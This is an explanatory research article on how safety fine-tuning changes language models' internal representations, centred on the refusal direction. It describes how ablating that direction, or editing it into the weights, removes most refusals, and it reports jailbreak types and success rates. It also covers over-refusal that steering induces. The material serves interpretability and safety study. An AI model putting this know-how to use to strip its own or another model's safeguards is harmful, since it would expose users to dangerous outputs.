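# How Safety Fine-Tuning Changes Attention and Hidden Representations in Language Models

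## What safety fine-tuning trains and where its effects can be seen

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model so that it refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then train it to follow instructions. Jain, Lubana and colleagues point out in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) that the model will then attempt any task that it is able to do and that a user can put into words. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning after instruction training to stop the model from carrying out harmful tasks.

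Safety fine-tuning usually changes only a model's learned weights, not its architecture. Researchers can therefore run the same prompt through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare what happens inside it. They mostly compare hidden states, the vectors a model holds for each token at each layer, and attention weights, which set how much one token's update draws on each earlier token. These comparisons are of practical interest because the internal changes might explain why some safety-trained models refuse only the kinds of harmful request they saw in training, while others also refuse kinds they never saw.

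### One request through a transformer

Jain and colleagues compare the requests "Design a bomb", "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs". Only the first is harmful, so neither "design" nor "bomb" alone is enough to tell whether a request is harmful, and the model has to combine them.

It starts by cutting the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a vector for each. Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The running total for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Leaving out a normalising step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

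$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. From each token's hidden state, a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ by multiplying with learned matrices. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

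$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The sum stops at $i$ because a token cannot draw on later tokens. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, passes the result through an output matrix, and adds it to token $i$'s hidden state.

As an example with invented numbers, let $d = 4$, and let the query at "bomb" have dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the keys of "Design", "a" and "bomb". Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Two-thirds of what this head writes at "bomb" comes from "Design". Suppose fine-tuning raises the last dot product from 2 to 4. The weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The dot product for "Design" is still 4, but its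 weight has dropped by almost a third because the weight on "bomb" rose and the weights in a head always sum to 1.

Attention weights also reflect only half of what a head does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, another survey (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, from the value and output matrices, which determine what it sends. Training could therefore change the information a head sends without changing any attention weight.

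After attention comes the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the rest are learned weights. An MLP processes each token position separately, but once attention has combined information from "Design" and "bomb" at one position, an MLP there can respond to the combination.

After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. When a chat model begins its reply, the last position usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Whether the reply opens with "I'm sorry" or "Sure" depends on the hidden state at that position, so researchers often measure it there.

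### What each training method rewards

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest method. Developers collect harmful requests $x$, pair each with a refusal $y$, and train the model to make each token of the refusal more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training set normally also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, since otherwise the model could do well by refusing everything. The loss rewards the model equally for reproducing the refusal text whether it produces "I'm sorry" because of the request's meaning or because the request contains the word "bomb".

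Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses pairs of answers. For safety, the preferred answer $y^+$ is typically a refusal and the rejected answer $y^-$ a harmful reply. Averaged over such pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

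Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a departure from it. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can fall even while the refusal becomes less likely, provided the harmful answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Each pair's gradient is weighted most heavily while the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments a version without this weighting could make the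 model degenerate.

The form of unlearning that Jain and colleagues study minimizes the supervised loss on the refusal minus $\gamma$ times the loss on the harmful answer. The subtracted term directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Unlike DPO, this method has no weighting that shrinks once the model ranks the refusal above the harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on answers the model writes itself. A reward model scores each answer, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

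$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

What the model learns then depends on the reward $r$. It can simply reward refusing when the policy calls for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different reward, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. This reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however useful it is. A curt refusal might get 0.2, and a refusal with good alternatives, or a safe general answer, might get 0.6. This reward teaches the model something other than which requests to answer and which to refuse, so there is less reason to expect a single internal "refuse" signal.

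The last method concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method for its o-series models. Developers put the written safety policy into the prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answer, and then delete the policy from the prompt. Fine-tuning on the remaining text teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it, and an RL stage follows. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a variant in which a stronger reasoning model writes the examples for a weaker one. Fine-tuning still uses the supervised loss, but the target is longer because it includes the reasoning. This changes where researchers should measure internals, because the last token of the prompt no longer leads directly to a refusal. The reasoning comes first, and attention heads can attend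 to it when the model produces the first token of the answer.

These losses score text, not hidden states or attention weights. Changes to those internals are by-products that researchers have to find afterwards. A few methods, including SafeKey (covered in a later section), also add loss terms for the internals.

### Plain requests and disguised ones

A safety test is in-distribution when its prompts resemble those in the training data, for instance new but equally blunt requests for illegal help. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its prompts are of a kind that training did not cover. The usual OOD test is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which a new surface form moves the model away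 from refusing even though the harmful intent stays the same. Developers often train on known jailbreaks, so not every jailbreak is OOD.

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how wide the gap can be. They used supervised training on direct refusals to fine-tune the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The smaller training set had 800 illegal requests and 2,500 harmless ones, and the larger had 5,000 illegal requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which here is the percentage of prompts whose answers the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B labeled harmful.

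| Test prompts | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal requests | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Jailbreak Chat (role-play prompts) | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Self Cipher (request framed as a cipher) | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Past Tense (request put as a question about the past) | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Persuasive Attack (request wrapped in persuasion) | 84.0 | 92.0 |

Training on more refusal data improved results on plain requests but worsened them on three of the four kinds of disguised requests. The amount of harmless data also increased, so the added refusals may not have caused the decline. A version trained on written safety reasoning scored between 0 and 44 on the same four kinds of disguised requests.

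Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts, because direct refusals are so easy to learn that the model comes to rely on superficial features of the training requests. They also argue that the model has the knowledge to do better, since the larger-set model's rates on the disguised prompts fell to between 5 and 32 when they sampled 64 answers per prompt and kept the best. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test requires just one refusal in 64 tries, which a model that occasionally refused at random would also produce.

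An older paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), proposes two reasons that jailbreaks succeed. The first is competing objectives. A prompt that orders the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement sets instruction-following against safety, and a refusal is unlikely after such an opening. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may be able to read a request in an encoding such as Base64 without having learned to refuse it. The two causes suggest different things to look for in the model's hidden representations. The model may never represent the request as harmful under mismatched generalization, whereas under competing objectives it could represent the harm and still comply.

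A very slight change in wording can also disguise a request. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 in two ways for the same figures for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model answered the request phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

The gap also appears outside small research models. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 open-weight models on the same hazardous prompts in plain and disguised form, and the share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% on plain prompts to 60.07% on disguised ones. The size of that drop is uncertain because an AI judge graded the answers. On disguised prompts, it passed 17.1% of the bad answers and flagged 29.7% of the good ones. It must have flagged a smaller share of the good answers to plain prompts, because it flagged only about 20% of all answers there, so some of the drop may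 come from grading errors. The best-defended systems now do much better. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted every attack its testers ran, though two other leading models had not.

A low harmfulness rate means little without a check for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), because a model that refuses everything has a harmfulness rate of zero. OpenAI therefore reported o1's results on both StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak prompts, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and found a better trade-off than GPT-4o's. Training on reasoning alone does not eliminate over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) traces one cause to RL that gives the reasoning and the final answer a single safety reward. The model can learn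 to abandon any risky line of thought, and then refuses even when a safe and useful answer exists.

### From internal change to safer behaviour

Showing that training made a model safer on unfamiliar prompts by changing its attention or hidden states requires separate evidence for three claims: training changed the internals, the changed internals altered the model's behaviour, and that same change accounts for the safety gain on those prompts.

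Comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning is enough to show that the training changed its internals, if there is a suitable control. Any further training changes the weights, so the comparison has to show a change specific to safety. Jain and colleagues, for example, compared the weight changes from safety fine-tuning with those from ordinary instruction training.

Comparing a model's internals before and after safety fine-tuning cannot show that the changes altered its behaviour. A classifier may detect harmfulness from information in a hidden state that the rest of the model doesn't use, so Barez and colleagues also call for targeted interventions. Jain and colleagues intervened by setting the model's weights to $W + \alpha \Delta W$, where $W$ is the weights before safety fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning made to them. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 separated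 harmful from harmless requests more sharply inside the model. Raising it above 1 made a model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that the weight change drives the behaviour, but weaker evidence about any particular hidden state or attention head, because scaling $\Delta W$ changes all of its effects together.

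The OOD gain is the hardest to explain. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks produce activations much like those of safe requests, so the weight change barely affects them. This is consistent with the idea that a model fails on disguised requests because its internal representations of them resemble those of harmless requests. But a model that resists disguises may do so for reasons other than a sharper internal separation between harmful and safe requests. The same training may also have included more varied data, added written reasoning, or made the model quicker to refuse in general. Even if the sharper separation causes the model to refuse plain requests, it could have no effect on disguised ones. A direct test would take a model with the OOD gain, undo only the internal change, and check whether harmful answers to disguised requests return.

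## Comparing a model before and after safety training

### Choosing the pair and the control

Developers of open-weight models often release a pretrained model, or base model, alongside its chat version. The two are easy to compare, but chat training teaches the model to follow instructions, read the chat template, write like an assistant and refuse, all at once. A hidden state at the last template token could change for any of these reasons.

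A cleaner comparison uses two models that differ only in safety data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that adding just 3% safety examples (a few hundred) when fine-tuning a model like LLaMA made it substantially safer. Researchers can train one copy of a model with such examples and another without them, and both copies will follow instructions. The second copy serves as the control, and it should get the same number of extra harmless examples so that both copies see the same amount of data.

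Let $m$ be some internal measurement, such as the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Write $m_0$ for its value in the starting model, $m_S$ for the safety-trained copy and $m_C$ for the control. The effect of the safety data is then

$$(m_S - m_0) - (m_C - m_0) = m_S - m_C$$

The starting model's value, $m_0$, cancels out when we subtract the control copy's change from the safety-trained copy's change, but it is still worth measuring because it shows whether the safety data added to a gain or prevented a loss. Suppose $m_0 = 10$, the safety-trained copy has $m_S = 16$, and the control copy has $m_C = 14$. The safety-trained copy gained 6, but 4 of that came from further training of any kind, so the safety data added 2. If instead $m_S = 10$ and $m_C = 8$, the difference is again 2, but the safety data only prevented a loss.

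Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, caused no obvious drop in Llama 3's safety but a severe one in Qwen2.5's. Llama 3 did become less safe after training on Dolly, another harmless set. It complied with 60% of one benchmark's harmful requests, up from 12.75%, even though the researchers had first filtered out examples likely to damage safety. A control trained on harmless data therefore has to start from the same model as the safety-trained copy, and its result may depend on which harmless data the researchers picked.

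Results can also differ by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 checkpoints trained from two base models, harmfulness scores differed between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. General ability also varies by seed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for turning base models into chat models, reports average scores from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70B model across three seeds. Even a single checkpoint can give inconsistent results. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran one twice under matched conditions, and its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. A small internal difference between one safety-trained model and one control is therefore weak evidence of an effect of safety training.

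The choice of base model also affects what safety training does. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that had different data at the end of pretraining. The versions refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, then diverged under the same DPO recipe. The F statistic, which compares variation between versions with variation between seeds, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. A base model may also already have had safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, and put these into the pretraining data.

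### Deriving and testing the refusal direction

Once researchers have a pair, they need something to compare. A common choice is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, derived from average hidden states. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model. For each layer $l$ and each template token $i$ after the instruction, they averaged the hidden states $h$ over each set and took the difference:

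$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

This gives one candidate vector per layer and token. Each vector includes every average difference between the two sets, such as topic and phrasing, so it may not represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested each candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind. They kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, with little other effect on the model's behavior.

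To add the direction, they replaced each hidden state $h$ at the chosen layer with $h + r$. This moves the average harmless state exactly onto the average harmful one. To ablate it, they scaled $r$ to length 1, written $\hat r$, and removed the part of every hidden state that lies along it, at every layer and token:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

An invented example with two-dimensional hidden states shows both operations. Let the harmless states be $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$, with average $(2, 1)$, and the harmful ones $(4, 6)$ and $(6, 4)$, with average $(5, 5)$. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The value of $\hat r \cdot h$ is 2 for the harmless average and 7 for the harmful one. Suppose the model refuses whenever $\hat r \cdot h$ exceeds the midpoint, 4.5.

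| State $h$ | $\hat r \cdot h$ | State after adding $r$ | New $\hat r \cdot h$ | State after ablating $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless $(1, 0)$ | 0.6 | $(4, 4)$ | 5.6 | $(0.64, -0.48)$ |
| Harmless $(3, 2)$ | 3.4 | $(6, 6)$ | 8.4 | $(0.96, -0.72)$ |
| Harmful $(4, 6)$ | 7.2 | $(7, 10)$ | 12.2 | $(-0.32, 0.24)$ |
| Harmful $(6, 4)$ | 6.8 | $(9, 8)$ | 11.8 | $(1.92, -1.44)$ |

Adding $r$ pushes both harmless states over the threshold, so the model refuses those prompts. Ablating $\hat r$ brings every state's value to 0, so the model answers every prompt. The states still differ after ablation, but the harmful and harmless averages are both $(0.8, -0.6)$.

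In the same example, researchers could instead ablate a direction $\hat b$ taken from a different model. If $\hat b$ is at right angles to $\hat r$, removing it leaves every $\hat r \cdot h$ unchanged, so the model still refuses. If $\hat b = (1, 0)$, which partly overlaps with $\hat r$, the harmful states become $(0, 6)$ and $(0, 4)$, with $\hat r \cdot h$ values of 4.8 and 3.2. The model then refuses one request but answers the other.

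Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to answers that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

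They also built the ablation into the weights by removing $\hat r$ from the output of every matrix that writes to the hidden state. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged that the altered Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of harmful requests. The altered Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% with its default one. Some refusals in Llama 2 evidently do not depend on the ablated direction.

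*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports further exceptions. Ablating the direction reduced refusal of harmful prompts in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama models, but increased it in Qwen and Gemma models. Adding the direction at its natural size made the Qwen and Llama models refuse harmless prompts but had no effect on Mistral or Gemma. In every model, though, a weak signal along the direction predicted that the model would make an unsafe tool call. Because the effects of ablating and adding the direction varied, researchers have to run the causal test on each model they study.

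The addition test needs its own control, since any large change to a hidden state might disrupt the model enough to change its answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes adding random vectors of length 1 for comparison. The random vectors did not produce the same rise in refusals, so the effect was specific to the direction tested.

### Moving directions from base models to trained ones

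*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used these tools to compare base models with post-trained ones. It mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in three versions: the base model, the developer's Instruct model, and a model with supervised fine-tuning only (SFT). For refusal, it added Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, without SFT versions. The Tulu 3 project, not Meta, trained the Llama SFT model from the base model, so it is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model.

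Researchers who compared base Llama with Llama Instruct found that many of their measurements barely changed with training. To locate factual knowledge, they copied hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded where this pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". The resulting maps for the two models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven data sets.

The truthfulness direction also carried over. Du and colleagues computed it the same way as the refusal direction, but from true and false statements in five data sets, and tested it on a sixth. On statements about which country a city is in, the base model's direction classified Llama Instruct's hidden states with 95.9% accuracy, against 94.7% for Instruct's own. Across all six data sets, the base model's direction was never more than 2.3 points worse. Adding or subtracting it to steer the trained models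 flipped their "TRUE" and "FALSE" verdicts about as well as using their own directions did. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the two never differed by more than 0.04.

For refusal, they computed directions from 128 harmful prompts from the AdvBench data set and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, choosing the most effective layer and token as Arditi and colleagues had. They tested on 100 prompts of each kind and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table shows the share of prompts that the Llama models refused.

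| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Base | base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SFT | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFT | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SFT | base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | none | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Instruct | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Instruct | base | 0.95 | 0.08 |

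The results are clearest for the Instruct model. Ablating its own refusal direction almost eliminated refusal, ablating the SFT model's direction removed most of it, and ablating the base model's direction had little effect. The base model's direction was also nearly at right angles to the other two. The SFT and Instruct models were trained separately from the same base model, so the cosine similarity of 0.36 between their directions suggests that the two training efforts arrived at partly overlapping directions.

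The SFT results are harder to interpret. Ablating the base direction left refusal at 0.99, and ablating the SFT model's own direction lowered it only to 0.79, so neither direction removed most of the model's refusals. Adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, more than the 59% that the base model refused. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse in general, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in Instruct. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of DPO, since the two models also had different supervised training. The SFT model may also still respond to the base direction in particular. Adding a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Du and colleagues do not report such a test.

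Adding the base direction again had little effect in the other two families. It raised refusal of harmless prompts to 0.27 in Qwen's chat model and 0.09 in Gemma's, compared with 0.68 and 0.75 for the models' own directions. Ablating the base direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 0.98 to 0.87 in Gemma, but from 0.85 to 0.13 in Qwen, nearly as far as ablating the chat model's own direction (0.04). Du and colleagues count both families as failed transfers, which understates how well ablation transferred in Qwen.

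Part of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal may come from how the prompts were formatted. The truthfulness tests used the same plain text format for every model. In the refusal tests, the trained models got their official chat templates and the base models got improvised ones, except base Qwen, whose template had the same format as its chat version's. For Llama, the chosen direction came from the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in Instruct. But token position alone cannot explain the failures, because Gemma's two directions both came from the last token at layer 23.

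The base direction may also be a poor estimate, because base Llama refused only 21% of harmful prompts, which left few refusals for choosing the best candidate direction. The true refusal rate could be somewhat higher. Nguyen and colleagues note that base models do not reliably use the stock phrases that keyword counts are based on.

### Whether safety training creates refusal

Base models often refuse harmful requests even before safety training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The base models refused only about 3% of harmless requests.

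One objection is that these were not pure base models. Commenters on the post noted that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, so Qwen 1.5's may have too. Web text from after ChatGPT's release also contains chatbot refusals. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. But many of its refusals were blunt, and when the researchers steered it with its own refusal direction, it often produced statements that it did not understand or could not help. Such statements are common on the internet, and a model trained to predict text could reproduce them without any concept of harm.

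How often a base model refuses also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Kissane and colleagues later found that Pythia 12B, another base model with documented pretraining data, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when given a preamble describing a helpful and polite assistant. They gave no figure for harmless requests with that preamble, so the model may have been refusing everything. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2 1B on 60 AdvBench prompts. Ablating the direction computed from that base model had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts and had a working refusal direction.

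Safety training does not always introduce refusal as a behavior, but it could still build a new internal mechanism for it. The evidence differs by model family. Kissane and colleagues took directions from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma and applied them to the base versions. Adding the directions caused refusals, and ablating them removed most of the refusals the base models already made. Together with Du and colleagues' ablation result, this is good evidence that chat training in Qwen mainly strengthened an existing mechanism.

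In Gemma, the chat direction worked in the base model, but ablating the base direction removed few of the chat model's refusals. This could happen if training kept the old signal and added a new one. A direction computed from the chat model would then include both signals, while ablating only the old one would leave the new one to trigger refusals. In the LLaMA 1 family, ablating the base direction did not stop the chat model, Vicuna 7B, from refusing, although ablating Vicuna's own direction did. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 Instruct. In these models, training did more than strengthen the signal found in the base model, since the trained model can refuse without it.

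Labunets offers an explanation of how training could build a new direction. Consider the supervised loss on the first token of a refusal. Its gradient with respect to the final hidden state is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector for token $k$, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $r$ here stands for the refusal's first token. If every refusal in the training set opens with the same word, the term $-w_r$ is the same for every harmful request. Training then pushes all their hidden states in a similar direction, whatever the topic. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, training steps on refusals did move hidden states along the refusal direction, and steps on other completions moved them the opposite way.

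Labunets also fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. More varied openings made the refusals harder to remove by ablating a single direction. This supports the idea that the training text shapes the direction. It is weaker evidence that training creates the direction from nothing, because the model had already learned to refuse before this fine-tuning.

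None of these comparisons separates the effect of safety data from that of the rest of chat training, but Nguyen and colleagues come closer. They fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety data set, with either plain answers or answers that included written reasoning. They also trained a third version of each model on a somewhat different set of prompts with ORPO, a preference method that, like DPO, uses pairs of answers. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the reasoning version ended up furthest from the other two. Because the plain and reasoning versions shared their prompts, the gap between them most likely comes from the reasoning text. They did not train a control on harmless prompts alone, so some of the shift away from the base model could come from learning to follow instructions.

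## Measuring how far harmful and harmless requests separate in hidden states

The refusal direction runs between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. It does not show how tightly the requests cluster around those averages, or which weight changes moved the clusters apart. Jain and colleagues studied both questions by training a small transformer on an artificial language, which let them define exactly what makes a request unsafe and compare three safety methods from the same starting model. They then checked some of their findings on Llama models, and later work has changed our understanding of those Llama results the most.

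### An artificial language with unsafe requests

A request in this language consists of operators, which stand for tasks such as "design", and operands, which stand for things such as "bomb". Each operator is a one-to-one substitution rule, such as replacing every *a* with *c* and every *b* with *a*. An input has two operators followed by 15 to 25 operand tokens. The correct answer is the operand sequence after both substitutions.

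The operands come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that randomly expand each symbol into several others until only words remain. Jain and colleagues used four such grammars and varied each operator's substitution rule between them, so the model has to infer from the surrounding operands which rule applies.

To define safety, they marked some symbols at the third of one grammar's six levels as mostly safe and the others as mostly unsafe. Of the ten operators in the safety training data, two are unsafe with any operands, two are safe with any operands, and six are safe with operands from mostly safe symbols but unsafe with the rest. These six work like "design", which is harmless before "cycle" and harmful before "bomb". An input is unsafe if both of its operators are unsafe for its operands. The model should respond to unsafe inputs with a null token, which serves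 as a refusal.

The transformer has about three million parameters and six layers. Jain and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps on the grammars and substitutions, then trained copies for another 10,000 steps using supervised safety fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, each at a higher and a lower learning rate. The methods produced almost identical behavior on ordinary inputs, with all six resulting models following at least 98.6% of safe instructions and producing the null token for at least 99.6% of unsafe ones.

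### Distances to two averages

Jain and colleagues measured activations inside each MLP, just after its nonlinear function. For each layer they computed the average activation on safe inputs, $\mu_S$, and on unsafe inputs, $\mu_U$. An input $x$ with activation $a(x)$ then gets the score

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert$$

The score is positive if the input lies closer to the safe average and negative if it lies closer to the unsafe one. The separation is the average score of safe inputs minus the average score of unsafe inputs.

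In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, safety training moves only the unsafe inputs. The safe inputs stay at $(0, 6)$ and $(0, -6)$, so their average stays at $(0, 0)$.

| | Unsafe inputs | Unsafe average | $\tau$ of each safe input | $\tau$ of each unsafe input | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $(2.5, 6)$, $(2.5, -6)$ | $(2.5, 0)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| After | $(8, 6)$, $(8, -6)$ | $(8, 0)$ | 4 | −4 | 8 |

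After training, for example, the safe input at $(0, 6)$ is a distance of 10 from the unsafe average and 6 from the safe one, so its score is $10 - 6 = 4$.

In the small transformer, separation was greatest in the deeper layers. It was larger after DPO or unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, and larger at the higher learning rate. Measuring separation therefore reveals differences between these methods that do not appear in ordinary test scores.

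One weakness of separation as a measure is that it depends on scale. Doubling every coordinate in the example would double the separation to 16, but the clusters would overlap exactly as much as before. Jain and colleagues therefore also used the Fisher criterion, which divides the variation between clusters by the variation within them and so does not depend on scale. The Fisher criterion also rose with safety training, as did the accuracy of k-means, an algorithm that groups points without seeing their labels.

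A second weakness is that the measure can average activations over several output positions, where the model is already writing null tokens for unsafe inputs and ordinary answers for safe ones. Some of the separation could then come from the different outputs rather than from how the model represents the request.

Safety training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. A cluster's covariance matrix describes how its points spread around their average. The matrix's singular values are the variances along the cluster's main axes, and their sum, called the nuclear norm, is the total variance. In the last layer of the model trained with DPO at the higher learning rate, a single axis came to account for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's variance, compared with 12% for the largest axis of the safe cluster.

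This dominant axis describes how unsafe inputs differ from one another rather than how they differ from safe ones, so it is not necessarily the refusal direction. In the invented example, each cluster spreads vertically while the averages differ horizontally. The artificial task may also produce an unusually narrow cluster, because every unsafe input has the same answer, whereas real refusals vary more in their wording.

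### What the weight change adds, and to which inputs

To find out why the clusters form, Jain and colleagues looked at the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers. Write $W$ for this matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ for the change that safety training made to it. A singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$$

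Each part responds to an input $a$ to the extent that $a$ points along $v_i$, and it adds output along $u_i$. The $v_i$ therefore show which inputs the change affects, and the $u_i$ show what it adds to their outputs.

A small invented case has two input numbers and three output numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

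| Input $a$ | $Wa$ | $\Delta W a$ | Output after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| Unsafe $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 1.6)$ | $(0.6, 0.8, 1.6)$ |
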